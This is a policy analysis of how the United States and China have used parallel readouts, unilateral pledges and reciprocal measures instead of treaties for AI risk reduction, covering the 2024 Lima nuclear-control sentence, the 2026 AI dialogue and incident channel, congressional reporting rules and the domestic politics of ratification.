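# Reciprocal unilateral measures and parallel declarations in US–China AI risk reduction

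## What forms can restraint take short of a treaty?

On September 25 and 26, 2026, as Chinese President Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a government dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but the two governments issued no joint document.

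Matching announcements are one of several ways rival states can commit to restraint without a treaty. Restraint here means forgoing, limiting or disclosing an activity that could harm both sides, such as testing a weapon or leaving a military decision to a machine. Two governments can negotiate a single text, each can publish its own, or one can act first and see what the other does. Washington and Moscow tried all three with nuclear arms. These options have come up again for AI because the United States and China lead its development, and a formal agreement between them would be politically difficult for both governments.

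Four dangers recur in the discussion. The first is military use. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, Sisson describes how a government could start a crisis by using an AI-enabled weapon or surveillance system provocatively. The second is an accident, in which such a system fails and the other side mistakes the failure for an attack. Colin Kahl, an American contributor to the same collection, adds misuse by third parties, who could use advanced models for cyber or biological weapons, and loss of control, in which frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) escapes human direction. Sisson notes that nobody has an accepted method for estimating how likely any type of AI-powered military crisis is, which makes it hard for two governments to agree on what to limit first.

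### Six forms, from treaty to lone pledge

A treaty is a single text that governments negotiate and that binds them under international law. An American president can make one only if two thirds of the senators present agree. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides on ratification.

An executive agreement is also a single negotiated text, and it binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does. But the president can conclude it without a Senate vote, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, and reports that almost all new binding agreements are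 now executive agreements. China has a comparable division, in which its cabinet, the State Council, approves agreements that do not need the legislature's approval.

In a joint statement, both governments issue the same negotiated text, usually without meaning to create legal duties. Leaders or ministers approve it without a legislative vote. The standard example of a text with political weight but no legal force is the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, is now working on a definition of such texts. Fife (2026) explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the Commission's drafting committee settled on written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The phrase "as such" allows for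 indirect effects, for instance when a non-binding text helps to interpret a treaty.

Parallel statements are separate national texts on the same matter, timed or worded to correspond. Each government drafts and clears its own, so neither has to accept the other's vocabulary, but this creates ambiguity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' published accounts (readouts) of the May 2026 summit and found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it.

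In reciprocal unilateral measures, each state commits itself by taking a step on its own authority, and whether it continues or extends that step depends on the other's response. A government might suspend a type of test for a year and offer to renew the suspension if its rival does likewise. The best-known design is GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension reduction), the psychologist Charles Osgood's plan for announced, limited steps that invite the other side to reciprocate. The executive can usually act alone, though a step that needs new law or money also needs the legislature's approval.

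The last form is a unilateral pledge that one government makes without expecting others to reciprocate. The government writes the pledge, approves it under its own procedures, and keeps it whatever others do.

| Form | Does it bind in law? | How does it end? | What counts as a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | Under its own withdrawal terms, by consent, or on narrow legal grounds such as the other side's serious breach | Conduct contrary to the text, for which the other party can claim legal remedies |
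| Executive agreement | Yes | As for a treaty; in US practice the president can usually withdraw alone | As for a treaty |
| Joint statement | Usually not | Either government abandons it | Conduct contrary to the shared words; the sanction is political |
| Parallel statements | Usually not | Each government drops or reinterprets its own text | Conduct contrary to a government's own text |
| Reciprocal unilateral measures | Usually not | The state stops, typically because it sees no adequate answer | Secretly resuming the activity while professing restraint; open resumption after no answer is within the terms |
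| Unilateral pledge | Only if it is public, clear and made with legal intent | At will if political; not arbitrarily if binding | Conduct contrary to the pledge |

When two governments share a text, any dispute over a breach is about the same words. With parallel statements, each government can keep to its own version while the other feels cheated. Under reciprocal measures, a state that resumes an activity will say that its rival failed to reciprocate, and the rival may believe that it did.

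### When a promise made alone binds the state

A state's promise can have legal force even if no other state has accepted it. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974).

In 1973, Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France declined to appear, but French officials made several public statements about the tests during 1974. In June, the embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric series would "in the normal course of events" be the last. On July 25, the president told a press conference that he had made clear this round would be the last. On October 11, the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he agreed, when someone pointed it out, that he had omitted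 the earlier qualifier.

The ICJ found that the French statements, taken as a whole, bound France, because France had made them publicly and with the intention of committing itself. In September, before the defence minister's remarks, Australia's attorney-general had told the Australian Senate that in legal terms his country had nothing from France to protect it against further tests. The Court required nothing in return from Australia, and no acceptance or reply from any other state. Because France was bound, it held that Australia's claim no longer had an object.

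The precedent is limited. The finding let the Court avoid ruling on whether the tests were lawful, and *Word Made Law*, a journal comment on the judgments, points out that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable decision. France also gave up little, since it could now continue its programme underground. In two later cases, both decided in 1986, the Court examined other official statements and found no sign that the states concerned had intended to bind themselves legally.

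The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) draws ten guiding principles from the case law. A declaration by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the state by virtue of office; other officials can bind it only in fields where the state has authorised them. The declaration must be clear and specific, and where there is doubt the narrower reading prevails. It places no duty on another state unless that state clearly accepts one. A state cannot arbitrarily revoke a binding declaration. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

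The requirement of clarity can keep official statements from being legally binding. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, made statements to the Conference on Disarmament about the security of states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the content of the statements supported their doubts. The September 2026 texts would probably not be binding either. In them, the two governments promise to exchange views and set up a channel but show no sign of legal intent, so a court would have very little to hold either government to. The texts' modest format is not an obstacle, since a communiqué from the French president's office was among the statements that bound France in 1974.

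If a government declares that its restraint will last only as long as its rival's, ending that restraint once the rival abandons its own would be hard to call arbitrary under these rules. In principle, then, a reciprocal unilateral measure could be legally binding while it lasts and still leave the government free to respond to its rival. Governments seldom want even that much obligation, and careful drafters avoid any wording that suggests it.

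Unilateral acts can also become general law. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed American rights over the continental shelf off the US coast. Other states made similar claims, and by 1958 the doctrine was part of a Geneva convention. They had a strong reason to copy him, because the doctrine enlarged what every coastal state could claim. A state that copies another's restraint gives something up, so the example is weak evidence of how readily restraint would spread.

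### What Congress gets to see

Since 1972, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to report to Congress every binding international agreement except treaties submitted to the Senate. The State Department's rules long excluded non-binding texts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. Bradley, who had examined almost thirty years of reporting with two colleagues, considered this exclusion a potentially large loophole.

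Congress narrowed the gap in its oversight of non-binding instruments in December 2022, through a law that took effect in September 2023. At least once a month, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of each "qualifying non-binding instrument", and it must later publish most of these texts. An instrument qualifies if the United States negotiates, concludes or carries it out with a foreign government or other foreign body, and if it is likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or the chair or ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of one of those committees requests it in writing. Instruments that rest on the authority of the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

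The statute does not mention parallel statements, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers them. The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), extend the test to any "set of documents" and make form irrelevant to significance. The factors that count include a text's importance to relations with another country and the interest that Congress or the public takes in it. An AI dialogue that two presidents announce at a summit ranks high on both. Under the rules for binding agreements, officials should also check whether an apparently unilateral undertaking is part of a larger bilateral set.

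However, the Act covers only instruments made with a foreign counterpart, and a text that each government wrote for itself is arguably not one. The rules also exempt, "in most instances", texts that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials, if they are made public within 30 days. The White House published its fact sheet the same evening. The fact sheet most likely falls outside the reporting duty. If a committee leader requested it, the argument about significance would no longer matter, but it would still be unclear whether two separate texts make one instrument.

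A written protocol for the incident channel would probably qualify under the Act, since the two governments would have to agree on it. But if the Pentagon concluded it on its own authority, the defence exemption would apply. That exemption would also seem to cover the memorandum on crisis communication that, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries have agreed to conclude. Reciprocal unilateral measures can stay outside the Act, because each government can act under its own law without any common instrument to report.

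### Why governments choose informality

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson identified four reasons governments choose informal agreements over treaties. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate as conditions change, or reach agreement quickly. But informal agreements are less reliable. A state that signs a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it, and Lipson argued that an informal promise is easier to disown because the state has staked less on it.

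Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treated the choice between hard and soft law as one of degree. Commitments vary in how strongly they oblige, how precise they are, and how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to someone else. Softer arrangements are easier to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and cope better with uncertainty, but harder ones make promises more credible. A commitment can be strong on one of these dimensions and weak on another. Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter are legally binding but very general, while a government can announce an exact limit on its own conduct that has no legal force. AI changes fast enough to make a detailed text obsolete within months, which strengthens the case for soft forms, but the two governments' distrust of each other strengthens the case for hard ones because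 it makes credibility more important.

How well an informal commitment holds up depends on what each side expects in return. Robert Keohane, in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, identified partners exchange things of equal value in a set order, as in a prisoner swap. In diffuse reciprocity, a state follows a general standard and trusts that others will treat it well over time, much like ordinary courtesy between neighbours. Reciprocal unilateral measures depend on the specific kind, but no agreed text establishes which steps are equivalent. If the United States delayed the release of a powerful model and China responded by tightening export controls on one, each government would have to decide for itself whether the two steps were worth the same. A government that pledges restraint without expecting a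 response avoids that calculation, but it then has nothing to withhold if the other side does nothing.

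## What have Washington and Beijing said about AI, and do their versions match?

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the pledge in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they described this as long-standing policy and attached no conditions. American officials later invited China to match it. The pledge covers more than the order to fire. Software that judges whether missiles are on their way helps to inform a president's decision, so humans must stay in control of that step too.

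On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. The three Western governments did not make their own pledge conditional on a reply, so it remained unilateral.

### Geneva, May 2024

Twelve days after Dean spoke, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The two governments did not issue a joint statement.

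Both governments called the talks constructive, but their readouts otherwise have little in common. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions against China's AI sector. They also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Each government published only its own complaints, so the readouts show almost nothing about where the two delegations agreed. In August 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

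### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They issued no joint document, but each government published its own readout. In nearly the same words, both readouts say the leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both also call for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. The readouts are parallel statements in form, but the shared sentence matches too closely to have been drafted separately, so officials must have agreed on it in advance, much as they would have for a joint statement.

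American officials had wanted a sentence like this since at least Dean's remarks in May. In July, China had suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. A line in a readout let Beijing accept the principle without reopening those talks. It is unclear who drafted the line or whether China received anything for it.

The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision. Under the Lima wording, a state could let software combine its radar and satellite data, rank the threats and recommend a strike, as long as a person made the final choice. The 2022 wording calls for human control over those earlier steps too. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to the Lima sentence, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine order a launch. Lima does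 show that a pledge by one side can eventually draw a similar statement from the other, though this one took more than two years and was weaker than the original pledge.

### Beijing, May 2026

The renewed talks on AI appear to go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but the main texts from that summit contain little about them. Liu, who compared the two governments' accounts, lists the contents of the White House fact sheet: the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a return visit by Xi, Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, North Korea, rare earths, Boeing aircraft, farm goods, and new boards for trade and investment. AI does not appear in that list or in her summary of the Chinese account. She mentions it only as one of the hardest questions, along with advanced chips, military technology and Taiwan, that the new Board of Trade seems designed to leave aside.

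By July, however, journalists were writing as if the two governments had already agreed to AI talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former officials thought such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A photo caption with the article dates the agreement to the Beijing summit but names no official or document, so it is uncertain who announced the talks and on what day. Liu's comparison suggests that neither government featured them prominently among the results.

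China's Commerce Ministry gave a clearer account at a briefing on September 24. Its spokesman said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks, in the United States. By calling it the first, the ministry did not count the Geneva talks, or at least treated the trade track as a fresh start.

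The negotiators changed too, from diplomats and security officials in Geneva to the two men who were also negotiating tariffs in 2026. This gives AI a regular place in a negotiation both leaders want to succeed, but it also means a breakdown over trade could disrupt the AI talks.

### Washington, September 2026

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent spent part of those pre-summit meetings on a channel for AI incidents. American officials then announced plans for the channel before Trump and Xi met. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on September 25 that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet at 11:29 p.m. Washington time that night.

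Beijing did not comment immediately, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported. The state news agency followed about six hours after the White House, with Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry posted its list of eight results within another hour. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses from both sides:

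| Point | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
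| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Each version has three sentences in the same order, with almost the same verbs. Officials may have agreed on an English text that each government then adjusted, or Chinese drafters may have worked from the American version, which came out six hours earlier. Either way, the two texts have a common source, as they did at Lima, but this time each government visibly edited the wording.

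The dates differ slightly. The Chinese wording is "in November" and the American is "by November", which some readers would take to mean before the month begins. An October session would have met only the American wording, and a December session would meet neither. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese account that He and Bessent had already held the first.

The two accounts differ more on what to call the technology. According to Berkowitz, the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House attributed the agreement to the two leaders. Trump had adopted the term because he disliked the word "artificial". The Chinese Foreign Ministry, which published its statement later the same day, and Xinhua both used "AI" throughout and did not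 mention any agreement on terms.

Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the two texts probably have the same scope. Researchers normally reserve the term for a system far more capable than people, and under that definition there may not yet have been any "SI incident" to report through the channel. A government that wanted to avoid reporting something embarrassing could exploit this narrower meaning.

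A more serious problem is that neither clause defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. In the Chinese list, AI is the seventh of eight numbered items. The promise of a military memorandum on crisis communication comes after the numbered items, and nothing connects it to the AI item. If an AI-enabled drone malfunctioned near a warship, officials might have to decide during the crisis whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both.

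The Chinese list also contains nothing on human control of nuclear weapons. China's side of that commitment still rests on the 2024 readout of a meeting with a different American president.

### Two agendas for November

On September 28, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue. According to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he also stressed the central role of the United Nations. China had taken the same position in Geneva. The AI clauses of the September texts do not mention the UN.

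Basic arrangements were still vague on October 8, when a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the first session would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the Chinese department in charge but did not name it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, an item from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Her answer fits the Commerce Ministry's account, in which the trade negotiators run the dialogue.

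The fullest Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a semi-official commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two countries first agree on categories and grades of AI risk, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails to report. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice. It quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could build trust with China sooner than the federal government could.

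In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. According to the same report, Trump had agreed to the channel in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

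Both agendas cover incidents, but they differ in how much they would require of a government. If the two sides exchange testing methods, each is free to ignore what it hears. A reporting duty with a deadline and consequences for not reporting would be far more demanding, and the two governments would need to agree on a detailed text to create one. The Chinese proposal is more ambitious, but it came from a commentary account, so Beijing can easily disown it.

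### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which went further than anything in the September texts. He listed the agreement among the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

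Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a single air-defence gun picks a target, while the last would require it only for launching a major operation, after which individual weapons could select targets without human involvement.

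The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, although the Chinese armed forces' English-language news site carried the text. It presents the AI sentence as a proposal by Xi, not as something both leaders had agreed on, whereas it says elsewhere that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for the relationship. The remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI.

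Xi's sentence is compatible with Bessent's account, since AI that always remains under human control would not launch operations by itself. But China could accept the general principle and still reject any military rule Washington derived from it. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

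The wording on human control has changed with each text:

| Text | What it covers | What it asks of humans |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Control and involvement |
| Both readouts from Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | "Any military decisions", or only major actions and operations | Involvement |
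| Xi at Shenzhen, according to Xinhua | AI in general | Control |

Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the Lima sentence, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a list of targets that he has no time to check is involved in the decision without controlling it. Bessent's office also limits the value of his account, since a Treasury secretary does not normally speak for the armed forces. He was describing what two heads of state had said, and although they could commit their countries, his interview does not.

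### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue met in November as planned. Some headlines suggested that it had started. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, is based on Bessent's speech of November 10, in which he said only that Washington had begun the work by "establishing a new dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the speech as heralding "a new Shenzhen dialogue", but Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue.

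On November 17, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. It added that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also described the session as still to come. Abiri called the September agreement a good first step but noted that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

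Neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may count the conversation between Trump and Xi as the promised exchange. Even if a session did take place, it had produced no agreed definition of an incident and no published procedure for the channel by early December. Trump and Xi's next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

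### Which differences matter?

Some of the differences simply let each government address its own public. Each put its own country first in the name of the dialogue. Trump can tell Americans that he has renamed the technology, and the White House has updated its website accordingly. A menu entry there read "Lead the World in AI" in September, but "Lead the World in SI" by the time the White House published *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) in November. Chinese officials can keep saying "AI" without appearing to take vocabulary from Trump. By issuing separate texts, the two governments avoided a quarrel over a word that probably doesn't affect what either must do.

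Some of the other wording conceals a dispute over Taiwan. In September the Chinese Foreign Ministry based the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House used "fair and reciprocal" in the title of its fact sheet, and in November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". Only the Chinese wording includes "respect". When Liu compared the May texts, she found that Beijing's idea of strategic stability included respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, while the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet. Guo described the AI dialogue as part of building this same relationship. If Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing could therefore argue that the basis for the AI talks had gone. China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

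The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an "incident". The Chinese commentary on the November agenda concentrated on models that escape control. In his CNBC interview, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, and the Americans had complained of Chinese misuse as early as Geneva. If criminals attacked an American hospital with a Chinese model, Washington might expect a warning through the channel, while Beijing might see an ordinary crime that didn't require one. Each could believe that it had kept its word. To resolve this, the two governments would have to agree on a list of events, since they already use the same word and more careful translation would not help.

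Claims that only one government has made are the least reliable. The supposed agreement on the term "super intelligence" has little practical importance, and China's usage contradicts it. Bessent's account of Shenzhen matters much more, because if the Chinese military fielded a weapon that chose its own targets, American officials might accuse Xi of breaking a promise that his government has never published. Beijing could likewise quote Bessent's broadest version against an American weapon. In Lima the two governments avoided this problem without signing anything, because each published the same commitment under its own name. Beijing could confirm Bessent's account without further negotiation by publishing a similar sentence on military decisions in a readout.

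## Why do formal agreements cost so much at home?

Trump and Xi could remove most of these ambiguities by approving a single text. Each would then have to defend it at home against the charge that he had made concessions on a technology his country wants to lead. Trump would have to answer to Congress. Xi faces no opposition party, but some Chinese security officials distrust American technology and motives. Survey experiments also suggest that the Chinese public objects when its government breaks its word.

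### The price of a Senate vote

If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can stop a treaty. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines how presidents overcome such opposition. It lists major arms control agreements involving Washington and Moscow since 1945. Congress approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats. Of the other two, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, before a vote. The difference in success rates is not statistically significant, so it is more useful to compare what each president had to give in return for approval.

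Kreps and colleagues begin with a formal model in which politicians weigh arms spending against everything else a country could buy. Politician *i* values a given level of spending at

U_i = (1 − m_D) + g_i × m_D / (m_D + m_F)

where m_D is the share of national resources that the home state spends on its military and m_F is the adversary's share. The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the home state's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by g_i, the weight the politician puts on it. Hawks have a high g_i and doves a low one.

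A politician's preferred level of spending is therefore √(g_i × m_F) − m_F. Suppose the home state spends 0.4 and the adversary 0.25. A dove with a weight of 1 would prefer to spend 0.25, so would cut even if the adversary did not. A hawk with a weight of 2.25 would prefer to raise spending to 0.5, and would accept a cut only if the adversary cut too.

This gives a dovish president a problem with the Senate. Presidents know more than most senators about whether an adversary will comply with a deal. When a dove says that a treaty is safe, senators can't tell whether he has good information or just wanted the cuts anyway. He can reassure them by winning the support of a colleague of theirs who knows defence well and is more hawkish than most. Such a senator would demand far more in return for endorsing a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so his endorsement is informative even if everyone knows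 that the president made concessions to get it. The concession is usually extra military spending in areas the treaty does not cover, which is the "ratification premium" of the title.

The four cases that Kreps and colleagues examined fit the pattern:

| Agreement | President | Result | Main concession at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | Senate approved both parts, 88–2 | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which his aides wanted anyway |
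| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Withdrawn without a vote | Defence budget increase of about 4 per cent |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Approved unanimously | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | Approved, 71–26 | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years |

Carter came closer to getting SALT II ratified than the result suggests. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on defence, offered to support the treaty if the defence budget grew by at least 4 to 5 per cent in real terms, rather than the 3 per cent Carter had requested. On December 12, 1979, Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and after that no increase would have been enough. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START. He promised $80 billion for modernisation when he submitted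 the treaty and added more after the 2010 midterm elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted for over a year, still withdrew his support, and Obama had to rely on Bob Corker's endorsement instead.

Four cases are too few to fully separate the effect of the president's reputation from that of relations with Moscow, which were worse in 1979 than in 1972. Partisanship is also hard to separate from hawkishness, because a senator who wants to deny the president a victory votes the same way as one who distrusts the Russians. Kreps and colleagues concluded that growing polarisation raises the premium for Democrats and encourages them to avoid ratification altogether.

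A president would find it harder to offer concessions in return for Senate votes on an AI treaty. A president who limits one kind of missile can win votes by funding another, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending increases that Carter and Obama promised. With AI, senators would probably want more spending on military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. China has complained about those controls at almost every stage, so a concession that won over the Senate might lead China to reject the treaty.

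### Trump and the hawks in his own party

Trump has shown little interest in an agreement, although his reputation ought to make one easier to sell. On September 24, 2026, the day of his summit talks with Xi in Washington, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, that "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day did not support that claim about China. He said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

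Trump had explained his reasoning to reporters in Ireland earlier that month, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, first author of the ratification study, told the network that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have praised AI's value in global competition, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

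Officials were less categorical than the president. On the day of his post, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described discussions on the subject the president was rejecting in public. The president may have wanted the benefits of an understanding without defending limits on American companies, or he may not have known or cared how far the talks went. In the model, a president can be so hawkish that he rejects even the smallest concession the other side requires, so he never brings the Senate a deal, even though it would believe him if he called one safe.

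Congress has given Trump further reasons for caution. On November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, two Republican committee chairs published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They were Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their staff had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings, including from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

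In their foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs also cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. They write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to catch up. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, counted twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

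None of the five headings in the recommendations mentions talks with Beijing. Legislators who accept the chairs' account could easily see an exchange of testing methods as help for companies that had copied American work. But some of the chairs' evidence supports talking to China. They report that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A ban that applies to federal contractors would do nothing about copies criminals already have. The Chinese government has more influence than Congress over what Zhipu releases next.

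The chairs can't impose any of this by themselves. However, Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Chip exports expose the president to similar criticism. His administration has eased some controls and approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina expert forum published after the May summit, Paul Triolo noted that some people in Washington still wanted to use supply chains as a weapon more often. Lawmakers who want tighter chip controls can write them into law. If they did, Trump could no longer relax those controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, and Beijing would have less reason to offer any.

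Specialists may also hesitate to argue for compromise. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in the Washington foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 foreign policy and national security professionals. Respondents' opinions on China varied noticeably, but many perceived "hawkflation", a drift towards tougher positions, and about a quarter had noticed professional pressure. A president who wanted credible people to endorse an agreement with China would be asking them to take a career risk.

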